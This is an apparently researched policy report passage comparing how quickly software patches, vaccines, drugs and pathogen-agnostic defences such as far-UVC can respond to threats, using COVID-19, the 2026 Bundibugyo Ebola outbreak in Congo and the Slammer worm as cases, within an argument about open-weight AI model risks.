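Replacing a device that cannot be patched removes the flaw, an option that has no counterpart in public health. In 2019 Medtronic found that it could not adequately update some of its older insulin pumps to protect them from nearby attackers, and it offered replacements to the roughly 4,000 American patients it believed were using them. Factory controllers are harder to replace because other machines may work only with the old ones.

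### Where premise 1 holds

Software repair is quick when one company both writes and delivers the fix, as with browsers, cloud services and phones that still have support. For ordinary office computers, developers usually write patches promptly, but many owners install them late. Repairs are slow or unavailable for many cheap connected devices, unsupported equipment, much industrial machinery and flaws in chips. They are also slow for some medical devices, even when a patch exists.

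These exceptions matter even though they are few, because some of them run power stations and hospitals. If a developer releases the weights of a model that is good at attacking industrial controllers, quick browser updates will not protect a refinery that cannot patch its controllers until its next shutdown in two years. Still, the refinery's owners can often disconnect a controller from outside networks or buy a safer one that is already on sale. By contrast, there may be no vaccine to buy in the first months of an outbreak of a new disease.

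## Why do vaccines and treatments take months or years?

A vaccine for a new disease usually takes longer to test and manufacture than to design. The American company Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. American regulators authorized it 340 days later. Researchers spent most of that time testing whether the vaccine worked and was safe, and it took many more months to make enough doses and inject them.

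### From a genetic sequence to immunity

Work on a vaccine now usually begins with the germ's genetic sequence. A laboratory can read the sequence within days of receiving a good sample, but someone then has to share it. A team in Shanghai had the sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 by January 5, 2020, and other countries got it on January 11.

Researchers then choose an antigen, the part of the germ that the vaccine will show to the immune system. This step was so quick for COVID-19 because scientists had spent years studying SARS and MERS, which are caused by related viruses. They already knew that the spike protein on the surface of these viruses was a good target and how to hold it in the right shape. Scientists can do such research long before an outbreak, at least for known virus families.

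Next, developers test the vaccine in animals and make a first batch clean enough to inject into people. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a study by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, found that each stage of development traditionally takes about a year or more. Developers can go faster with a platform, a standard way of making vaccines in which little changes except the antigen. In the best-known platform, mRNA, the vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the antigen. In 2020 regulators accepted safety data from earlier vaccines made on the same platforms and let developers run some animal tests alongside the first human trials.

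Human trials come in three phases. Phase I tests safety in a small group, and Phase II tests a larger group to find the best dose and check for a good immune response. Developers can combine the first two phases. Pfizer and BioNTech compared several candidates and doses at once and were ready for the large Phase III trial in 13 weeks, while Moderna ran separate trials and took 19 weeks.

Phase III, which tests whether the vaccine prevents disease, usually takes 26 to 48 months. Typically half the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo, and the researchers wait for some of them to fall ill. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases.

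How long the researchers wait depends on how common the disease is. Let n be the number of people in each group, a the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill each month, and e the share of cases the vaccine prevents. The trial then collects C cases in about

t = C / (n × a × (2 − e)) months.

Suppose a trial has 15,000 vaccinated and 15,000 unvaccinated people, the vaccine is 95% effective, and the researchers need 150 cases in total. If 0.5% of the unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the researchers wait about two months. If only 0.05% fall ill each month, the wait is about 19 months, and a small outbreak may end before the trial is finished. Trials of treatments have the same problem. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), a yearly review of readiness for pandemics, researchers ended a trial of the drug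 favipiravir against Ebola because the outbreak was waning.

Even if a trial quickly shows that a vaccine protects people, checking its safety takes longer. The FDA wanted COVID-19 vaccine developers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Large trials can still miss rare harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 100,000, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated volunteers has only about a 14% chance of including at least one case.

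Regulators usually take about 12 months to review the results. They reviewed the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a month, partly because they read the data as it came in. CEPI estimates that ordinary development also includes about a year of waiting for meetings, decisions and handovers, and that COVID-19 developers cut this wait to less than three weeks.

Much of the usual delay protects investors rather than patients. Most vaccine candidates fail, so companies normally wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. In 2020, governments took on much of that financial risk. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production in early summer, while Phase II trials were still running, and would have had to discard the doses if the vaccine had failed. Governments can also pay for spare factories before an outbreak, although these need trained staff and products to make between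 outbreaks.

Vaccinating a population takes months because people are injected one at a time, and cold storage makes delivery harder. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine initially needed freezers at about −70°C. Recipients also need time to develop immunity. In the company's trial, volunteers received a second dose three weeks after the first, and researchers began counting cases a week after that. Spending on spare freezers and trained vaccinators can shorten delivery, but it can't eliminate the wait for immunity.

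### COVID-19

Moderna made its first batch 42 days after the sequence became public and gave the first injection on March 16, 2020. Its Phase III trial began on July 27, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Of the 342 days from sequence to authorization, design took two days, preparation for the first injection took about nine weeks, the early human trials took 133 days, and the large trial and review took 144. AI tools that design antigens faster would have saved almost no time, though they might help more with a virus that scientists understand less well.

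Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was slightly quicker. British regulators authorized it on December 2, 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. By then the world had counted more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. Joi (2022), in *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, calls these figures likely underestimates.

CEPI's 326 days end at authorization, before anyone outside the trials had received a dose. The United States had one of the best vaccine supplies, but it took until May 25, 2021, 500 days after the virus's sequence was published, to fully vaccinate half of all adults. Many of the oldest and most vulnerable Americans were protected sooner.

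Poor countries waited much longer. COVAX, a partnership of CEPI, the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and the vaccine fund Gavi, bought vaccines to share among countries. It had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. CEPI blames a shortage of early money, export bans and difficulty expanding production. Rich countries had signed contracts for the first doses before COVAX could. The Serum Institute of India was to be COVAX's main supplier, but India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic surged. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose, compared with more than half of the world's population. A year later, the share in low-income countries was still only about a quarter.

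### Influenza, Ebola and HIV

The 2009 influenza pandemic should have been an easier case, but Americans outside the trials still waited nearly six months after the virus was identified for the first vaccinations. Factories already made influenza vaccines every year, and regulators treated the new one largely as a change of strain, so developers did not have to wait for a Phase III efficacy trial. American scientists identified the virus in mid-April, the FDA approved vaccines on September 15, and vaccination outside the trials began in early October.

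The vaccine came too late for many people. American infections peaked in late October. Officials had predicted in the summer that 120 million doses would be ready by mid-October, but fewer than 30 million were available at the end of the month. Manufacturers grew most of the vaccine virus in chicken eggs, and it grew poorly. In the Southern Hemisphere, the main winter wave had already passed, and donated doses began to reach poorer countries only in early 2010. So even when a vaccine can skip the efficacy trial, slow production can delay the response.

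These vaccines still arrived quickly by historical standards. Development usually takes about a decade, and according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders, the fastest vaccine before COVID-19 took four years. Money is part of the reason development takes so long. Canadian government scientists and their colleagues showed in 2005 that an Ebola vaccine protected monkeys, but no company expected to make much from it, and human trials did not begin until 2014, during a large epidemic in West Africa. Within a year, a trial in Guinea found that the vaccine gave strong protection. European and American regulators approved it in late 2019.

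HIV still has no vaccine more than four decades after scientists identified it in 1983, and the obstacle is the virus's biology rather than a lack of money. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. But the virus mutates rapidly, covers its surface proteins with sugars that hide them from antibodies, and inserts its genes into human cells. People almost never clear it on their own, so researchers have few examples of natural recovery to copy. The best result in a large trial was 31% protection, in Thailand in 2009, and several later trials failed.

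Researchers may never find a vaccine for some viruses, however much they spend, and drugs may then be the main defense. HIV still has no vaccine, but drugs have made it a manageable disease for people who can get them. One drug, lenacapavir, prevents nearly all infections with two injections a year, and American regulators approved it for that use in 2025.

### Drugs and antibodies

The fastest treatments are usually drugs that doctors already have. Factories already make them and doctors know their side effects, so researchers only have to find out whether they help with the new disease. In March 2020, British researchers began RECOVERY, a large trial that tested several existing drugs in hospital patients. On June 16, 157 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and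 a fifth among those on oxygen. Dexamethasone reduces the patient's inflammation and does not attack the virus, so new variants did not make it useless.

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, shows why trials are necessary. The FDA authorized it for emergency use in March 2020 on weak evidence and withdrew the authorization in June, after trials had found no benefit. Remdesivir, an antiviral that its maker had already tested against Ebola, received emergency authorization on May 1, 2020, 111 days after scientists published the virus's genome. It shortened recovery for some patients, but a large WHO trial found little effect on deaths.

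An antibody treatment gives the patient ready-made antibodies, so it can work within hours or days. Developers can find candidates in the blood of people who have recovered. The first antibody treatment for COVID-19, Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab, received U.S. authorization after 303 days, just before the vaccines. But factories have to make antibodies in living cells, which is expensive, and early COVID-19 patients needed an infusion at a clinic.

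These antibodies also stopped working as the virus changed. Each one binds to a small part of the spike protein, and a mutation there can prevent it from binding. The FDA withdrew its authorization of bamlanivimab as a single treatment in April 2021, about five months after granting it. By the end of January 2023, no antibody against the virus was still authorized in the United States. Vaccines are less vulnerable to mutations because they prompt the immune system to make many different antibodies, as well as cells that recognize other parts of the protein. But COVID-19 vaccines also became much worse at preventing infection.

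A new antiviral takes longest, because chemists have to find a molecule that blocks the virus, reaches the right tissues and does not poison the patient. Pfizer started its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, from a compound it had made after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Even with that advantage, the United States authorized the pill 711 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, about a year later than the first vaccines. In its main trial, the pill cut hospital admissions and deaths by nearly 90% among unvaccinated patients at high risk, but they had to start it within a few days of falling ill, so a drug like this also requires a quick test.

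### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Tests count as ready when regulators have approved accurate ones that clinics can use on the spot, and treatments when a first regimen has emergency authorization.

Organizations differ on when to start counting toward the 100-day vaccine goal. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* counts from "the recognition of the threat", whereas GloPID-R also allows the count to begin when scientists sequence the germ. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat counts from the declaration of a pandemic threat. WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, so by that count Pfizer and BioNTech needed 307 days rather than 326. All these counts leave out the time before anyone recognized the threat. The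 first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019.

On day 100, regulators would have authorized the vaccine for some people and factories would be ready to produce it at scale, but most people would still be waiting for a dose. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has called for a "second 100 days mission" to make and distribute the doses. Even if both plans worked perfectly, the response would take closer to 200 days than 100.

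CEPI estimates how long each stage took for COVID-19, how long it could take if every developer copied the fastest one, and how long it would have to take to meet the goal:

| Stage | First COVID-19 vaccines | Best current practice | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | About 8 weeks |
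| Efficacy trial | About 16 weeks | About 15 weeks | Results come after first use |
| Application and review | About 5 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 1 week |

Developing a vaccine takes a total of 250 to 300 days under best current practice, and only if researchers have already made vaccines for the same family of viruses. Reaching 100 days requires regulators to authorize a vaccine before efficacy results exist. They would rely on signs of a strong immune response and limit the vaccine at first to people at the highest risk, while the trial continued. CEPI would accept this only in a grave emergency and with safeguards prepared in advance.

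China and Russia did something similar in 2020, when both authorized vaccines without Phase III results. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use after 193 days, and Russia authorized Sputnik V after 213. CEPI sees no evident harm from these early approvals, but other countries were slow to trust the vaccines, and WHO took almost ten more months to list Sinopharm's. Even 193 days is almost twice the target, so dropping the wait for efficacy results isn't enough by itself to meet it.

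CEPI lists other preparations that would have to be in place before the outbreak. Researchers would need prototype vaccines for the most dangerous of the fewer than 30 virus families known to cause human disease, and immune markers that show early whether a vaccine protects. Hospitals and laboratories on every continent would have to be ready to start trials. Manufacturers would have to keep factories running between pandemics, and surveillance systems would have to detect the outbreak early. Much of this work would go into viruses that may never cause a pandemic, so companies have little reason to pay for it.

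The immune markers may be the hardest part. CEPI cites as a precedent Valneva's vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. Outbreaks are too unpredictable for an ordinary efficacy trial, so the FDA agreed to judge the vaccine by the antibodies it produced, and approved it in 2023. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that the agency suspended it in August 2025 because of serious side effects, mostly in people over 65. The antibodies may still have predicted protection correctly, but only about 3,500 people had received the vaccine in the trials, and a full efficacy trial would probably have included many more. Such a risk might be well worth taking in a pandemic that killed a large share of those infected, but for a milder disease it could lead to deaths and damage public trust.

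### What is still missing

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". It tracks 13 dangerous viruses, at least one from each family on WHO's priority list. Excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, fewer products were in human trials than before, and most of those were in Phase I. Only one vaccine, for mpox, had advanced to Phase III. Hantaan virus, which rodents carry, had no approved test, treatment or vaccine and nothing in human trials.

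Preparation for H5N1 bird influenza was much better, and 18 vaccines had approval from at least one regulator. The review found no approved treatment specifically for H5N1, although doctors can use general influenza drugs such as oseltamivir. Manufacturing knowledge is also poorly distributed. The Medicines Patent Pool (2026), which negotiates licenses for cheaper versions of medicines, responded to the review by calling for more manufacturing knowledge and capacity in low- and middle-income countries.

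Treatments have lost the most research funding, which fell by 63% in the 2023 financial year and another 39% in 2024, to less than a quarter of its 2022 level. Some decline was natural after COVID-19, but funding for treatments of the other diseases also fell, by 31% in 2024. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health closed a group of antiviral research centers that had received about $577 million. Funding for vaccine research fell by only 8% in 2024, and a vaccine against Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats, entered its first Phase II trial in 2025.

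Funding for platforms was rising until the United States began cutting it. In May 2025 the US government canceled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza. In August the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs, ended 22 mRNA projects. The government valued them at about $500 million, which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks was probably the most the contracts could have paid. BARDA let a few late-stage contracts finish, but the government said it would start no new mRNA vaccine projects through the agency.

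Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and said the money would go to safer and broader platforms. Protection against infection did fade quickly, but protection against severe disease lasted longer. Other platforms can also be fast: Sinopharm's vaccine, which used whole killed virus, entered Phase III 12 days before Moderna's. But manufacturers of killed-virus vaccines have to grow large amounts of the dangerous virus, while mRNA manufacturers need only its genetic sequence.

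American laboratories and companies had been developing 72% of the mRNA candidates in human trials, so the cuts affect other countries too. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that no other government was replacing the lost American funding for pandemic research. Some work continues elsewhere. A WHO-backed program has shared mRNA technology with 11 partners in low- and middle-income countries, and Moderna has added factories in Britain, Canada and Australia. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird influenza vaccine, less than a tenth of the value of the canceled American awards.

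## How far does an outbreak spread before a countermeasure arrives?

Premise 3 of the argument about open-weight models is that harm grows during the delay. A 100-day wait for a vaccine may be tolerable if infections double slowly, but the vaccine may come too late to help if they double quickly. People can often slow an outbreak long before they have a vaccine.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose an outbreak has caused N0 infections when the count starts, and the total doubles every d days. After t days it is

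N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d).

If total infections double every four days, they double 25 times in 100 days and grow about 34 million-fold. An outbreak that started with 300 infections would pass a billion on day 87 and reach ten billion on day 100, which is more than the world's population. Growth would slow well before then, because infected people would increasingly meet others who had already had the disease. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would come after the main wave.

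With a doubling time of 20 days, the same wait allows only five doublings. The total grows 32-fold, from 300 to 9,600, and the vaccine arrives in time for nearly everyone.

Growth depends only on t/d, the wait divided by the doubling time, so halving the wait has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. If infections double every ten days, they grow 1,024-fold in 100 days. Developers could hold that growth to 32-fold by delivering the vaccine in 50 days, but nobody has come close to doing that for a new disease. Health workers could get the same result with a 100-day wait by isolating enough patients to stretch the doubling time to 20 days.

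The same formula applies to early detection. If doctors notice this outbreak 20 days sooner, they start the response with a quarter as many infections. A vaccine that still takes 100 days then arrives when the outbreak is a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been.

An outbreak shrinks and eventually ends if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, De Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026) estimated that each patient in the first known outbreak of this rare form of Ebola infected 1.55 others at first, and fewer than one after health workers intervened. Getting from 1.55 to one requires preventing only about 35% of infections, and Uganda did it without a vaccine.

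### Ebola in Congo

The same virus, Bundibugyo, caused a much larger outbreak in 2026. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on May 15, after the virus had been spreading for weeks or months. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that the first known patient, a health worker, developed symptoms on April 24 and that a laboratory detected the virus 20 days later. Local laboratories mostly had tests for Zaire ebolavirus, a more common species. A model from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an animal infected the first person in mid to late February. If so, the virus spread unnoticed for longer than developers then took to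 start testing a vaccine in people.

That first human trial began in Britain on July 24, 70 days after the declaration (allAfrica, *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo*, 2026). A trial in Congo called Tumaini followed in late October. It began with Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus (ABC News, *1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine*, 2026). On November 30, volunteers in Bunia received the first field doses of a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India (AP, *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola*, 2026). WHO expects results from the trial in early 2027, according to a statement that allAfrica republished.

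The table lists these events with the nearest available count of confirmed cases in Congo. The first count comes from Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus*, and the last from Friedman (2026), in *Deaths From Ebola In Congo Exceed 6,000*.

| Date | Days since declaration | Event | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
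|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 15 | 0 | Congo declares the outbreak | 8 (May 14) | 4 |
| July 24 | 70 | First human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine | 3,748 (August 1) | 1,657 |
| Late October | About 160 | First volunteer in Congo receives Ervebo | More than 10,000 (October 27) | Nearly 5,000 |
| November 30 | 199 | First field doses of a Bundibugyo vaccine | 12,254 (November 27) | 6,025 |
| Early 2027 | More than 230 | Trial results expected | | |

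Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) gives a slightly newer WHO count of 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths on November 29. These figures include only confirmed cases, and fighting makes patients hard to find, so the true toll is probably higher.

A timeline of 199 days is fast for vaccine development. Moderna took 198 days to go from the published sequence of the COVID-19 virus to its large efficacy trial. But Congo confirmed more than 8,000 cases between August 1 and the first field doses, and about half of all confirmed patients have died.

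Ervebo was already licensed and doctors knew its side effects, but its trial began only about five weeks before volunteers received the new vaccine. Nobody knew whether Ervebo would work against Bundibugyo, and WHO's advisers were still considering new animal data on it in the summer. A stored vaccine saves little time if researchers must first find out whether it works against the virus that is spreading.

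### How the outbreak slowed

In late May, confirmed cases were doubling every four to five days, according to Mwenebitu and colleagues. The doubling time lengthened to about 20 days by the second half of June and almost 29 days by mid-July. The earliest figures probably overstate how fast the virus was spreading, because laboratories were also working through a backlog of samples. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimated an early doubling time of about ten days from detailed case and testing records.

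Congo had 125 confirmed cases on May 27. If cases had kept doubling every ten days, the total would have reached about 53 million by November 30, roughly half the country's population. No real outbreak would have kept doubling at that rate for so long, but the gap between 53 million and about 12,000 shows that the rate of spread can matter much more than whether a vaccine arrives a few weeks earlier or later.

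By autumn, growth was no longer exponential. WHO's outbreak notice *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 5,794 cases on August 26, and a later notice counted 11,613 on November 17, so the total took 83 days to double. In early October, WHO reported that weekly cases had barely changed over three weeks, from 475 to 487, and that about 220 people were dying each week. At that pace, each week without a vaccine meant nearly 500 more cases. If the total had been doubling every ten days, it would have grown by 62% each week.

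Mwenebitu and colleagues warn that national totals cannot show why growth slowed. Better isolation of patients, changes in testing, or a growing number of people who had already been infected could each produce the same curve. Some local evidence suggests that the response helped. In a joint statement, published by allAfrica as *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the United Nations, Africa's public health agency and their partners said that responders had brought most of the early centers of the outbreak under control. The responders had no approved vaccine and relied mainly on finding and isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. The organizations have an interest in presenting their work as a success, but they also admitted that the outbreak was still expanding elsewhere.

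Uganda also stopped the virus without a vaccine. *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) reports that the country declared its outbreak over on July 28, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Uganda had far fewer cases to trace than Congo when its response began.

The CDC model gives a sense of how much isolation and an early start can limit an outbreak. Mooring and colleagues began each simulated outbreak with one infected person who infected a random number of others. They kept 500 simulations that reached 50 deaths by May 24, then projected each one for 90 days with different shares of patients in isolation. None of the simulated patients received a vaccine. With 20% of patients isolated, 65% of the simulations reached at least 20,000 cases. Isolating 50% reduced that to 17%, and isolating 70% reduced it to 1%.

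The researchers also ran the model with 200 deaths by May 24 instead of 50, which is roughly like starting the response later. Even with 70% of patients isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 cases rose from about 6% to 42%. The model is simple and assumes that isolated patients infect nobody, so it may overstate the benefit of isolation. It also leaves out people's own efforts to avoid infection, which would make it overestimate the spread.

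### What a faster vaccine could have changed

A vaccine that met the 100-day target, counting from the declaration, would have been ready on August 23. By then Congo had about 5,500 confirmed cases, fewer than half of those it had counted by late November. A vaccine that fast could have protected many people, but it would have been too late for thousands of others, even if factories had already made the doses.

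The vaccine would also have been hard to deliver to the right people. The Tumaini trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed patient. This needs relatively few doses, but it works only if health workers know who the contacts are. In November the head of Africa's public health agency said that more than 80% of new cases were in people not on contact lists, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). Vaccinating whole towns would reach more of these people, but it would take many more doses and more staff in places where armed groups have attacked clinics.

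A faster vaccine and better contact tracing are partly complements. Without good tracing, a ring vaccination campaign misses many of the people who are about to fall ill. Tracing and isolation can work without a vaccine, as they did in Uganda, but a vaccine would make them safer by protecting the health workers who carry them out.

### Why Ebola is an imperfect guide

An AI-assisted attack could involve a virus quite unlike Bundibugyo, which scientists have known about since 2007. CEPI's *Bundibugyo Virus* says the organization had already funded vaccine research on the wider virus family. Researchers had also written trial plans before the outbreak. A vaccine against an unfamiliar virus would probably take longer to develop.

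Bundibugyo spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick or has died, and patients usually do not infect others before they have symptoms. Health workers therefore have a chance to isolate patients before they infect many others. Isolating people in time is much harder with an airborne virus that they can pass on while they still feel well, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. A new respiratory virus could therefore probably do more harm than the Congo outbreak while people wait for a countermeasure.

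This outbreak is also worse than a typical one, partly because responders are working in a war zone. Friedman reports that WHO had identified at least 94 attacks on health care by late November. A safer country with more laboratories and hospital beds might have contained the outbreak in its first weeks.

A vaccine would also have made little money. Gale reports in *As recoveries rise, doctors are finally learning how Bundibugyo Ebola behaves* that Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, with 193 confirmed cases between them. inSüdthüringen's *Wie fern ist ein Impfstoff gegen den aktuellen Ebola-Typ?* quotes the head of Africa's public health agency, who argues that countermeasures would already exist if the virus occurred in Western countries. That is hard to prove, but nobody had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in people in the 19 years between the virus's identification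 and this outbreak. Part of the delay therefore reflects neglect rather than a biological limit, and more funding before the outbreak could have shortened it.

### A computer worm that spread in minutes

The Slammer worm appeared on January 25, 2003, and infected servers running Microsoft's database software. Each infected server immediately began sending copies of the worm to random internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90% of vulnerable machines, and it eventually infected at least 75,000.

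At its initial rate, the worm would have infected 75,000 machines in less than two and a half minutes. It slowed down because its own traffic clogged the network and because it ran out of vulnerable machines, much as the disease with a four-day doubling time runs out of susceptible people. No company could have written, tested and distributed a patch in that time. Microsoft had released one six months earlier, but it was in effect a standing defense, protecting only the owners who had already installed it.

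Slammer disrupted cash machines, airline check-in and an emergency call center. But the worm existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting an infected server removed it. The owner could then install the patch to prevent reinfection. Network operators also slowed the worm by blocking the type of traffic it used.

Harm can therefore grow during the delay in both fields, so premise 3 does not by itself separate biology from computing. The bigger difference is how much people can repair afterward. Most of Slammer's victims had working servers again within days, while Congo's outbreak has killed more than 6,000 people. Some digital harm is permanent too, since a company cannot take back stolen medical records, and a patient may die if an attack closes a hospital. But a deadly virus threatens the life of anyone it infects, while a destructive worm does permanent damage mainly where people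 lack backups or depend on the machines for their safety.

### Diseases that do not spread between people

The growth formula does not apply to poisons or to germs that do not spread between people. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and news organizations in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Patients do not pass inhaled anthrax to others, so once investigators had found the letters and closed the contaminated buildings, few new people were at risk. Doctors gave antibiotics to thousands who might have breathed in spores.

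Delay still leads to more deaths in such an attack, because the antibiotics work best before symptoms begin. In 1979 an accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, some of whom fell ill weeks after the release. A quicker and more open response could have saved some of them. But deaths in such an attack can't exceed the number of people the attacker exposes directly, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading until it runs short of people to infect.

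Premise 3 is also weaker for contagious diseases that doctors can already treat. Plague can spread between people through the air, but common antibiotics cure it if patients take them early. A 2017 outbreak in Madagascar caused about 2,400 suspected or confirmed cases and about 200 deaths, and it was largely over within four months. In such an outbreak, patients wait for diagnosis and the delivery of existing drugs rather than for research.

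Congo's previous Ebola outbreak shows how short that wait can be. The government declared it in Kasai province in September 2025. The cause was Zaire ebolavirus, and an emergency stockpile already held Ervebo, a proven vaccine against it. Vaccination began within about ten days, whereas health workers in Ituri had to wait more than five months to begin testing the same vaccine against Bundibugyo. The Kasai outbreak ended by early December after 64 confirmed and probable cases. The vaccine was not the only reason, since Kasai was also remote and much more peaceful than eastern Congo.

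## Can clean air and protective equipment stop a pathogen nobody has seen before?

Health workers in Kasai could vaccinate quickly because they knew which virus they faced. An air filter traps particles whether they contain influenza, a new virus or soot, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first. Biosecurity researchers call this kind of protection pathogen-agnostic, and it is the closest biological counterpart to Chrome's sandbox.

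The main options are filters, fresh air, germicidal vapors, respirators and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light. Supporters have the highest hopes for far-UVC, but there is still little evidence that it prevents infections.

### How far-UVC works

Engineers have used ultraviolet light against airborne germs since the 1940s. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometers, which damages a germ's genetic material but can also burn people's skin and eyes. Installers therefore aim these lamps across the room above people's heads or enclose them in a box with a fan. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, and can shine on the whole room while people are in it.

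Proteins strongly absorb light at a wavelength of 222 nanometers. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this may stop a virus from infecting cells. A protein in the virus may pass the absorbed energy to the genetic material beside it, or the damaged protein may bond to that material.

Proteins also protect people from the light. The dead, protein-rich cells that form the outermost layer of skin absorb most far-UVC before it reaches living cells. Tears and the surface of the cornea protect the eye in a similar way. A virus is far smaller than a human cell, so the light passes through it.

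Unfiltered lamps can emit about 15% of their light at other wavelengths, according to *Far UV-C Radiation*, a paper from the ultraviolet industry's association, IUVA. The longer wavelengths penetrate deeper into skin. *Far-UVC*, by Miller, Eadie and colleagues, describes a 2015 study in which one of these lamps reddened human skin and damaged DNA in its deeper layers. Later studies that filtered out the longer wavelengths found no acute effects on skin, so a safe lamp needs a good optical filter.

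### Measuring clean air

One air change per hour means that a room receives its own volume of clean air every hour. Engineers express the effect of a lamp or filter in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the amount of extra fresh air that would reduce live airborne germs equally. Suppose an infected person keeps releasing germs into a well-mixed room. If ventilation supplies v air changes and a device adds e equivalent ones, the share of live germs that remains, compared with ventilation alone, is

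v / (v + e).

*Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (Kaufman, 2026) models one $500 far-UVC lamp, an Aerolamp, in a corner of a room six meters by five, with a 2.5-meter ceiling and three air changes per hour. For the median of 25 bacteria and viruses, the lamp added the equivalent of 11.6 air changes per hour when new, or 9.8 on average as it dimmed over 11,000 hours of use. That average raises the total from 3 to 12.8, so people in the room would breathe in about 23% as many live germs (3 / 12.8), a 77% reduction. A second lamp would raise the reduction only to 87%.

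Across the 25 microbes, a new lamp's figure ranged from 0.4 to 44 eACH, which corresponds to reductions of 13% to 94%. A new germ could fall anywhere in that range. People can switch on the lamp before identifying the germ, but how well it works still depends on which germ it is. Filters are more predictable because their effect depends mainly on the size of the particles that carry the germ.

Cleaning the air also does little to protect someone talking face to face with an infected person. At 12.8 air changes per hour, the number of live germs in the air takes more than three minutes to fall by half, but an infected person's breath reaches the other person in seconds.

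### Chamber and room tests

The best-known test took place in a sealed 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds, with three air changes per hour. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into the air and measured how many live bacteria remained with five ceiling lamps on. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022) reports that the number fell by 98.4% at the highest setting. By the formula above, that is 184 eACH, compared with the 20 air changes per hour that American hospitals must provide in operating rooms.

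Whether this setting is safe depends on which exposure limit is applied. An American body of industrial hygienists allows a dose of 478 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours for skin, and less for eyes, while the international guideline is 23. A person standing directly under a lamp at the highest setting would have received up to 415. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by a staff member of the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, describes the 98.4% result as within safe exposure limits, but the dose met only the American limit for skin.

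At a setting close to the international limit, the lamps removed 92% of the bacteria, equivalent to 35 air changes. A portable air cleaner would have provided about 6 to 15 in the same chamber. At a tenth of that intensity, the lamps removed only 29%.

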